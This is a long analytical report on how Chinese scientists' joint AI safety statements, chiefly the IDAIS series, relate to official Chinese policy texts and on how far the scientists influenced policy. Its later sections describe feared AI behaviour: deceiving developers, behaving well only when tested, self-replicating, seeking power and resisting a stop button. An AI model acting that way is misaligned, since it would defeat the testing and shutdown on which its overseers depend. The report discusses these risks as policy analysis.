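# Chinese scientists' AI safety statements and official Chinese policy: where they agree and where they differ

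## Who speaks about AI safety in China, and which texts are official

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. In international debate, the term mostly refers to large-scale harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Since 2023, leading Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with foreign colleagues, describing dangers from advanced AI and asking governments for specific measures. They sign as individuals, and their signatures don't commit any government. Over the same years, the Chinese Communist Party, ministries, diplomats and state standards bodies have issued their own texts, from a decision of the Party's Central Committee to voluntary guidance for companies.

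Chinese statements about AI safety come from speakers with very different levels of authority, so calling them all "China's position" is misleading. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), updated in October 2026, lists remarks by President Xi Jinping, a UN ambassador, a standards committee and a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all as evidence of a wish to coordinate on AI. The memo identifies every speaker correctly, but it groups a president who can direct the whole state apparatus with a professor who can direct an institute.

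### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The main series of joint statements comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which scientists and governance specialists spend a few days agreeing on a short text. Four people convened the first one in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

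*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) reports that the non-profit FAR.AI organised that first meeting with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series. According to IDAIS, the forum partnered with the Berggruen Institute for the Venice meeting, and with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the Shanghai meeting. Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, and the laboratory has ties to the state. The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting.

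Five Chinese signatories recur across the statements. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in the country. Zhang is the other Chinese founder. Xue Lan is a scholar of technology policy and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fu Ying, who is not a scientist, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

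| Meeting | Date and place | Theme | Confirmed signatories among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park | Global action on frontier AI risks | Yao, Zhang, Zeng |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Red lines for AI development | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng, Fu |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | AI safety as a global public good | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Fu (lists differ on Zhang) |
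| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Yao, Zhang |

The Oxford statement is dated 31 October 2023, the day the organisers released it. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) places the meeting earlier that month, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the exact days. The organisers' directory of participants marks Zhang as a signatory of the Venice statement, but the IDAIS list under the statement omits him. The London dates come from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang as signatories, but it is unconfirmed whether Xue, Zeng and Fu signed.

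The group signing alongside the five has varied. Four people with posts in mainland China signed in Oxford and thirteen in Beijing, including the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* later listed him among the initial signatories of a separate appeal of September 2025. Xue and Zeng have also spoken outside the series. At the end of April 2026, they joined American scholars in a public warning on Capitol Hill in Washington (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026).

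Gao Wen, an eminent computer scientist at Peking University, does not belong to this circle, and Gao's name is on none of the first four IDAIS lists. Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most tasks) and has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's leading group of about two dozen people. According to Sheehan, at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Yao pressed for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

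### Scientists with official posts

Scientists and officials are overlapping groups in China. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe academics as main channels for policy ideas and note that university presidents are generally Party officials. Xue is the clearest example of the overlap. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, from outside. Before signing appeals to governments, he chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology expert committee that issued a set of ethical norms for AI in 2021, and he led the drafting.

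Zeng sits on the same committee. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Singer and colleagues liken to a safety institute for the Beijing municipality. He has served on a UN advisory body on AI. Fu's career was in the foreign service. Yao's standing is more personal. He runs two Tsinghua units and has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

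People from state-linked bodies also appear further down the lists. Three heads or former heads of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research centre with government backing, signed in Beijing. The signatories in Shanghai included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Some of the people who write reports for the ministry therefore signed the Shanghai statement, although their signatures do not make it ministry policy.

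### The ranking of official texts

Chinese official texts differ in political authority and in legal force, and a text can have a great deal of one and none of the other. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that follows AI safety policy, sorts them by legal force, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Sorting them by political authority would put the Party's texts first.

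Decisions of the Party's Central Committee have the most authority. Roughly every five years, the Committee holds a Third Plenum to set out the leadership's plans for the economy and society. The decision from the July 2024 plenum contained one clause on AI safety. Such a decision binds Party members and, through them, the ministries and provincial governments that must turn its clauses into programmes or rules. AI developers have no duty under it until one of those bodies acts. Commentary published around a decision has much less authority. An official explainer followed the 2024 plenum, and then a senior official from Jiangsu Province published an op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper. The op-ed was more explicit about frontier AI than the explainer but had less authority.

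Speeches by top leaders have no legal force either, but lower-level officials adopt their wording. Xi spoke on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's biggest AI gathering. According to Concordia AI, he had never attended it before. People's Daily (2026) printed the Chinese text the next day. Two months later, the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opened with a line copied verbatim from the speech and described the framework as a search for answers to four questions Xi had asked in it. Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who both rank below Xi, gave speeches on AI governance in 2025.

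Companies must obey laws and regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, wrote the country's first AI-specific rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, in 2021 and 2022, and a regulation on generative AI followed in July 2023. Providers must, for instance, evaluate their systems. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a more recent regulation on AI companions and a proposal from legal scholars at Nanjing University for a single comprehensive AI law. This is the third such proposal from scholars, and these proposals have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them.

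In diplomatic texts, the government addresses other states. The best known is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which Xi introduced and the Foreign Ministry published. It commits Chinese diplomats to principles that foreign governments can quote back to them, but it creates no duty for Chinese companies. Statements at the UN Security Council work the same way, and so, largely, do declarations that China signs with others. The Bletchley Declaration, from a British-hosted summit in November 2023, placed no new requirements on its signatories, as Sheehan points out. An agreement that founds an international organisation is stronger, since its members accept the organisation's rules. Twenty-nine countries signed one on 16 July 2026, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records. The diplomats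 in charge come from the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which led the AI talks with Britain in May 2025. Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the CAC as taking part.

Norms, standards and guidance rank below the regulations. They include the 2021 ethical norms, which one ministry's committee issued and which Sheehan doubts represented the leadership's views at the time. They also include the AI Safety Governance Frameworks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published one each year since 2024 under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies. The first two versions carried out the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice of the third version from Xinhua,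 the state news agency.

It is debatable how much a non-binding framework matters. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the second version could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, that regulators can measure companies against the framework. So a company that ignores it breaks no law but may still have to explain itself to regulators.

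Reports from state-linked think tanks such as CAICT carry the least official weight. They bind no one and can describe a risk more frankly than a ministry would. Foreign readers encounter them alongside more authoritative documents. For example, Concordia AI's newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #24* covers a safety report from a state-affiliated think tank, a proposal by an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, and an official white paper on arms control, which is the only one of the three that states the government's own position.

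Official texts vary widely in rank, so the same words can carry more authority when a higher-ranking text repeats them. A phrase about keeping AI under human control appeared in the ministry committee's norms in 2021 and again two years later in the Global AI Governance Initiative, this time with Xi's endorsement.

### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and readers often need context to tell which one a writer means. Safety usually concerns accidents and systems that behave in unintended ways, while security usually concerns deliberate threats, such as hackers, hostile states or, in the official Chinese view, politically dangerous content.

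For years senior leaders have used a phrase that Sheehan translates as "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". *Anquan* can mean safety, in which case engineers should build systems that do not fail dangerously and that their operators can stop, or security, in which case the state should protect the technology from attack and keep it in Chinese hands. "Controllable" then means control by a human operator in the first case and by the nation in the second. Sheehan judged that the context of the older uses pointed to national security and sovereign control. Translating *anquan* only as "safe" may therefore make the leaders sound closer to the scientists than they were.

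Official translations do not settle whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". TC260 translates it as "safety" in the English title of its framework, but the same two characters form part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's own name. In *ChinAI #343*, a newsletter of translations, Ding translates the word as "Safety/Security" in the title of a CAICT report. The CAC's early rules required *anquan* evaluations to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and of material that infringed on citizens' rights. These evaluations had little to do with the tests for dangerous capabilities that a Western reader might expect from the term "safety evaluation".

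### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

The table lists the main joint statements with Chinese signatories beside the main official texts. It includes two open letters from 2023 that began outside China, one calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the other about the risk of extinction. Zeng signed both. The Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, the last day of the Oxford meeting, and its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai meeting closed. These gaps are so short that one text is unlikely to have shaped the other.

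| Year | Joint statements | Official texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (September); regulation on recommendation algorithms |
| 2022 | – | Regulation on deepfakes |
| 2023 | Open letter on a pause (March); Statement on AI Risk (May); IDAIS-Oxford (October) | Statement to the UN Security Council (July); regulation on generative AI (July); Global AI Governance Initiative (October); Bletchley Declaration (November) |
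| 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing (March); IDAIS-Venice (September) | Third Plenum decision (July); AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 |
| 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai (July); Global Call for AI Red Lines (September) | Ding Xuexiang's Davos speech (January); Li Qiang's Shanghai speech and the Global AI Governance Action Plan (July); Framework 2.0 |
| 2026 | IDAIS-London (April) | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (16 July); Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech (17 July); Framework 3.0 (14 September) |

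## How to tell whether scientists influenced policy

Chinese scientists warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Chinese leaders later promised to keep AI under human control. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) leans toward the view that the scientists persuaded the leaders. He describes elite scientists warning about AI risks, after which the Party and government issued clearer and stronger statements. He may be right, but the order of events alone cannot show it, because the same documents could have appeared in the same order for several other reasons.

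### Where the argument can fail

Similar statements by scientists and the state show that the scientists influenced policy only if the scientists spoke first and both sides meant the same thing. The officials must also not have got the idea from a source that both sides had read, and the scientists must have been giving their own view instead of one they knew the leadership would accept.

Officials sometimes spoke before the scientists did. On 31 October 2018, Xi told a Politburo study session that China must make AI "secure, reliable, and controllable", according to the Xinhua report in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The first IDAIS statement came five years later. Scientists who ask for controllable AI today can't be the source of that phrase, but they may still change what officials mean by it.

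Scientists and officials can also use the same words to mean different things. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI can be a global public good. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on that session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that Xi had borrowed the term directly from international statements such as the one IDAIS issued in Venice. But the Venice signatories used it for AI safety specifically, not for AI in general as Xi did. In the same forum, the independent researcher Kristy Loke connected Xi's wording with Chinese help for developing countries, which is a different policy. There is also a Chinese source older than the Venice statement. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published a report asking governments to fund safety research and share the results as public goods. Singer and colleagues identify Xue Lan as its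 lead drafter. Xi may well have taken the phrase from scholars but used it for a different policy.

Scientists and officials may also share a concern because both got it from the same foreign source, which is harder to rule out. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that almost every early article on deepfakes in the Chinese state media cited American research. The journalists drew on a Pentagon research project, work at New York University and a Buzzfeed video of a fake Barack Obama. A Chinese professor and a Chinese regulator could therefore both have worried about deepfakes in 2019 without reading each other's work.

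Scientists also choose their words with the leadership in mind. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, warns that savvy experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. They can speak much more freely when the leaders have not yet settled on a view. Ideas can pass from the leader to the scientist. For example, Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a political study guide for staff and students, lists an article by Peking University computer scientist Gao Wen on seizing the historic opportunity of AI. According to its subtitle, the article explains Xi's remarks on the subject.

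### Evidence that would count

For a scientific publication to have given officials an idea, it must at least have appeared before they had it. If officials had the idea first, the scientists may still have given it to them in some other way.

Distinctive wording is better evidence of influence. Sheehan starts from a finished regulation and traces each of its terms and requirements back through ministries, companies and public debate. His best example is "deep synthesis", which entered the Chinese AI vocabulary only in 2020. Technology companies promoted the term because "deepfakes" sounded more ominous, and the internet regulator, the CAC, then used it in the title of its 2022 regulation. Because the term was so new, its appearance in law suggests that the companies influenced the regulation. "Controllable" can't be traced to a source this way, because leaders had been using it for years.

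A distinctive requirement, like a distinctive word, can help show who influenced a policy. In 2020 a Chinese magazine drew on research by Chinese sociologists of labour to describe how delivery algorithms were exploiting couriers and putting them in danger. The public was furious. Within a year regulators had added protections for workers' pay and rest to the draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Because the rest of the rules were mostly about controlling online content, outside pressure is the best explanation for the addition. In this case scholars did influence a binding regulation, through a journalist's reporting and the public anger that followed.

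Someone who signs a scientists' statement and also sits on the committee that writes an official text can propose the statement's ideas there. But membership doesn't show that the person raised an idea or that colleagues accepted it. Showing that would require drafts, minutes or a participant's account.

The most direct evidence would be an official text that cites the scientists' work. A missing citation is only weak evidence that they had no influence, because drafters may cite only other official texts.

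### Five verdicts

With this evidence, an idea from the scientists' statements can end up in one of five places.

| Verdict | Test |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Scientists proposed the measure first, an official text contains it for the same purpose, and distinctive wording, a citation or a documented role in the drafting connects the two |
| Adapted | The same kind of connection exists, but officials gave the idea a different purpose or applied it to something else |
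| Parallel | Both sides hold the idea, but officials had it first or nothing beyond timing and acquaintance connects them |
| Unofficial | Scientists proposed it and no official text contains it, even if state-linked think tanks discuss it |
| Opposed | An official text or speaker rejects the idea or commits China to the contrary; silence is not enough |

"Global public good" would count as adapted if Xi's speechwriters took the phrase from the scientists, and otherwise as parallel. Some ideas are classed as parallel only because no outsider has seen the drafts, so the label does not rule out influence. Each classification should also name the official text, since a measure can appear in voluntary guidance but not in any binding regulation.

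### Gao Wen's paper and the 2021 ethical norms

Gao's work is the best early test, because he had unusual access to the leadership and a government committee published something similar soon afterwards. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) appeared in Chinese on 1 June 2021 in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, with Gao listed last of seven authors. They traced the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. They proposed assessing such a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. Sheehan draws attention to a passage in which they imagine a system that improves itself until it far surpasses people. Without enough countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result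 will inevitably be catastrophic".

On 25 September, less than four months later, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance published its ethical norms. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) contains a translation. The norms state that people must have the right to refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction with AI and terminate an AI system's operation at any time, and immediately afterwards they state, "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

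The case for influence rests partly on Gao's connections. He had lectured the Politburo at the 2018 study session, and he sat on the ministry's Strategic Advisory Committee with Xue Lan, who chaired the governance committee. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor and the paper's second-to-last author, was more closely linked to the norms. He was one of the governance committee's seven original members, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), and unless he had left by 2021, he was on the committee when it issued them.

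Other facts weaken the case that Gao influenced policy. His lecture came two and a half years before the paper, so he can't have been presenting its conclusions. Xinhua reported that he gave the Politburo his opinions and suggestions but didn't say what they were. Gao may or may not have influenced Xi's call for controllable AI at the same session.

The governance committee had also addressed much of this earlier. Its June 2019 principles included a section on safe and controllable AI, and the members promised to keep researching the risks of "increasingly advanced AI". The norms cite those principles and the State Council's 2017 AI development plan as the texts they implement. In the accompanying notice, the committee said it had considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. AGI is not on that list, and the norms' general provisions, which contain the sentence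 on human control, don't mention it either.

The paper's distinctive wording would help show influence if it appeared in official policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the paper meandering and picks out some of its odder proposals. For example, the authors suggest using evolutionary algorithms to give AGI human values, then call this extremely difficult and turn to copying a whole human brain in software. These ideas would be easy to recognise in an official text. The general provisions contain none of them, only a demand for human control that many people could have written.

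The 2021 paper cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", all standard reading among Western researchers worried about advanced AI. Committee members could have read the same works themselves. Huang hardly needed the paper either, since he had already written about a machine "superbrain" in 2015.

The paper's funder partly shaped its choice of topic. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national academy that advises the government, paid for the work through a consulting project whose title combines *anquan*, the word for both safety and security, with *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable". DigiChina's editor explains that "independent" in this phrase means free of problematic foreign dependencies or interference. The academy seems to have wanted advice on AI under national control, but the paper is about AI that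 escapes human control.

Gao's paper and the norms therefore count as parallel, unless a draft of the norms turns out to cite the paper or a committee member remembers Huang bringing it up. But scientists certainly helped produce the norms, because several of them sat on the committee that issued them. Xue and Zeng Yi were both founding members, and both later signed IDAIS statements. According to CSET, the norms do not specify any means of enforcement or any punishment.

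### Channels between scientists and officials

Expert committees are the best-documented channel. The Strategic Advisory Committee dates from November 2017 and advises on major AI projects. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists 27 members, including 17 from the national academies of science or engineering and five from industry. It is hard to tell how much the committee did, since CSET found press reports of only one full gathering after the launch. The governance committee that Xue chaired also heard from outsiders, reportedly including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who sent written recommendations to its first meeting.

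In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The alliance was led in practice by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were partners. The committee held workshops with academics and platform companies on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, the subjects of the CAC's first two AI regulations. Sheehan thinks the committee let the CAC learn about the technology and try out possible rules. Carnegie Endowment (2023) names CAICT and Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, which Xue heads, among the main sources of ideas for Chinese rulemakers.

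Some scientists speak to the leadership in person. The Politburo always invites outside experts to lecture at its study sessions, as CSET explains in its notes on the April 2025 meeting. The speaker at that meeting was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Another scientist, Tan Tieniu, lectured the standing committee of the national legislature in 2018 (the text is Tan 2018, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). An invitation is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because leaders also use study sessions to send signals to lower officials and to build their own image. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted in DigiChina's forum that Zheng specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, and she took his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest kinds of AI.

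Standards bodies bring in many more people. In December 2024 the industry ministry announced a 41-member committee of academics and company representatives to write AI standards, including standards for risk management. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) names members from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Standards documents often acknowledge the organisations that took part, but these lists are poor evidence of who shaped what. For example, China Electronics Standardization Institute's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018) credits thirty organisations in no particular order, including Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The list is no better evidence that Peking University shaped Chinese policy than that Panasonic did.

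Regulators also publish experts' commentary on new policy documents. After the second AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September 2025, the CAC's website carried an article by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Wang wrote that the framework's aims included protecting humanity's long-term survival (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The CAC was evidently willing to let readers understand the framework that way. But Wang was explaining a finished document, and his article does not show that he or his laboratory helped write it.

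### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The scientists' most visible success is the China AI Safety and Development Association. After Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, some of China's leading AI experts wanted a counterpart. Several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become that counterpart. The association appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews for their study, identify Andrew Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying as the key figures.

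The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A less expected member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industrial research body under the industry ministry with little record in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development interests.

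Fu has written that the association has government support. Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, but outsiders don't seem to know which department gave the support. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. In mid-2025 they could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for the association, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The American and British institutes also test frontier models, which the Chinese association showed few signs of taking on.

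Its founders adjusted their language for different readers. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. The text they presented in Paris also differs slightly between the two languages. The English version calls to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems without mentioning thresholds.

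Singer and colleagues think the association may already be influencing the leadership, citing Xi's remarks on "unprecedented risks and challenges" at the April 2025 study session. The evidence is thin and amounts to another parallel between scientists' statements and official policy. Xi spoke little more than two months after the association's launch. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agree in DigiChina's forum that "unprecedented" was new, but they trace his main safety phrase to 2018 and find precedents in earlier official texts for the measures he listed.

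Sceptics suspect, with some reason, that bodies like this one exist mainly to impress foreigners. At the time of the study, the association's website was only in English. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China abroad and that the government probably backed it mostly to secure a place in international discussions. The World Internet Conference's AI committee, which Zeng co-chairs, looks similar. China Daily (2024) reports that it has more than 170 members, including experts from international organisations, and describes it as a platform for international cooperation.

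*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* answers the broader suspicion that Chinese experts talk about AI risk only for foreign consumption. Most of the statements it quotes are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they would work very poorly as propaganda for foreigners. The essay allows that some experts may discuss AI risk to look like members of a global class of visionaries, especially those who came to the subject late and have said little of substance. Chinese institutions also share foreign warnings with Chinese readers. Tsinghua's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Science* whose co-authors include Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin.

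That reply is convincing about the scientists' sincerity, but it does not show that the association has any power in China. Singer and colleagues expect its real effect to come through its members, who gained political standing from the launch. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence already test models for dangerous capabilities or for content that the government considers harmful, though the quality of that work is sometimes unclear. If the association's founders are changing Chinese policy, the first signs are more likely to appear in how regulators use those tests than in the association's English publications.

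## Loss of human control over AI

Scientists and officials in China both warn that people could lose control of AI, but they use the phrase for three problems. The first is a malfunction, in which a system makes mistakes or exceeds its permissions. An AI office assistant might delete files that nobody told it to touch, for example, but its operator can stop it and repair the damage. The second is an escape, in which an advanced AI no longer follows human direction and people can't correct it or shut it down, even if they know something is wrong. The third is the state losing control of AI that works properly, for instance when citizens use a foreign chatbot that answers questions the censors would block.

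The remedies differ too. Careful engineering and narrow permissions prevent many malfunctions. To prevent an escape, developers would need a reliable way to align advanced systems, meaning to make them pursue the goals people intend, or they would have to not build them. Governments keep control of AI through licences, content rules and domestic suppliers, but these measures do little to align a model.

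The Chinese terms don't show which problem a speaker has in mind. "Controllable" can refer to control by an operator or by the nation. It can also refer to political control or cybersecurity, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, in DigiChina's forum on the 2026 World AI Conference. More recently, leaders have also warned of *shikong* (失控), loss of control.

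An AI that escaped all human control would also be outside the Party's control, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists among the Party's fears. Even an official who cared only about the Party's power would therefore have a reason to worry about such an escape, and could agree with the scientists without sharing their motives.

### Extinction warnings and the Security Council, 2023

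On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi signed it, as MIRI records, and so did Zhang Ya-Qin. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. Terrorists might wipe out humanity with a virus designed using AI that remained under human control, so a signature alone doesn't show that the signatory fears losing control of AI.

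In a March 2024 interview, Zeng said that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would see people the way people see ants. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that scientists have no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

Zeng had given the same warning to the UN Security Council in July 2023, at a meeting where China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also spoke. He told the Council that AI could replace humankind and cause its extinction, and that this was a risk in both the short and the long term. The long-term risk, he said, is that people have not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and finding one may take decades.

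Zhang Jun wanted to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He asked governments to regulate its development, set up warning and response mechanisms, and test systems throughout their life cycle. In his view, they should make sure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill autonomously, and people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

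The two speeches are closer in tone than in substance. A stop button works well against a malfunction, because the operator can see the fault and stop the machine. It protects people from a superintelligence only if someone notices the danger in time and the system doesn't interfere with the button. Zeng described a system that might well interfere. In the remarks that MIRI quotes, Zhang Jun mentioned no AI more capable than people, and his safeguards work best on machines that obey. His speech therefore fits malfunction better, although his "runaway" horse could also describe an escape.

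Zhang Jun spoke on 18 July, three months before the first IDAIS meeting opened, so his proposal for a stop button can't have come from IDAIS. The extinction statement had come out seven weeks before his speech and may have influenced his drafters, but it contained no such proposal. Zeng's warning doesn't seem to have embarrassed the authorities, since the *Global Times*, which is owned by the *People's Daily*, published Zeng's speech the next day.

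### The Shanghai statement of July 2025

The early IDAIS statements mostly described loss of control as a future danger. In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They also saw growing evidence that advanced future systems might deceive people and escape. The Shanghai statement's Chinese title calls for alignment and human control of advanced AI to protect human well-being.

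The scientists focused on deception because the usual ways of controlling a model depend on it behaving honestly. Developers test a model and retrain it to correct the faults they find. If the model behaves well only when it detects a test, they find nothing to correct and release it with its faults intact, and it could then escape human control.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described the statement as more urgent than its predecessors. The signatories asked developers to prove that their systems are safe, through rigorous evaluations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. They also asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for investment in systems designed to be safe from the start instead of patched later.

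Andrew Yao, one of the signatories, had warned a month earlier that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. At the time of the Shanghai meeting, he was more hopeful about the remedy. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that he noted experts' fears that people would struggle to control an AI smarter than themselves, but said good safety governance would let people live better lives. Loss of control was still on the agenda in London in April 2026, where the concern was increasingly autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua IIIS.

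The scientists took these warnings to officials in person. IDAIS reports that participants presented the Shanghai statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. They had done the same with the Beijing statement in March 2024, and the organisers say officials "expressed enthusiasm". Before the 2025 conference, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI points out that the official summaries of Hinton's meetings don't show which AI risks came up.

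### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official writing on AI escaping human control is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks. The first version, from September 2024, already contained an explicit loss-of-control scenario, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The scenario describes an escape rather than faulty software. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. It might then compete with humans for control.

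Six months earlier, the IDAIS signatories in Beijing had said that developers should not build autonomous systems that can replicate, improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. Of these abilities, the 2024 framework includes replication and power-seeking. It also includes self-awareness, which isn't on the Beijing list but resembles the uncontrollable machine consciousness in the 2021 paper that Gao Wen co-wrote. All these ideas were also common in Western books on AI risk. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* shows that the Venice signatories repeated the Beijing list, but they met in the month the framework came out, too late to have influenced it.

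The second version, released on 15 September 2025, described a more abrupt scenario, in which AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence beyond anyone's expectations and only then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Such a leap might not give people the time to react that a slow decline in control would. The preface said that recent progress in AI had already gone beyond expectations (Jiang).

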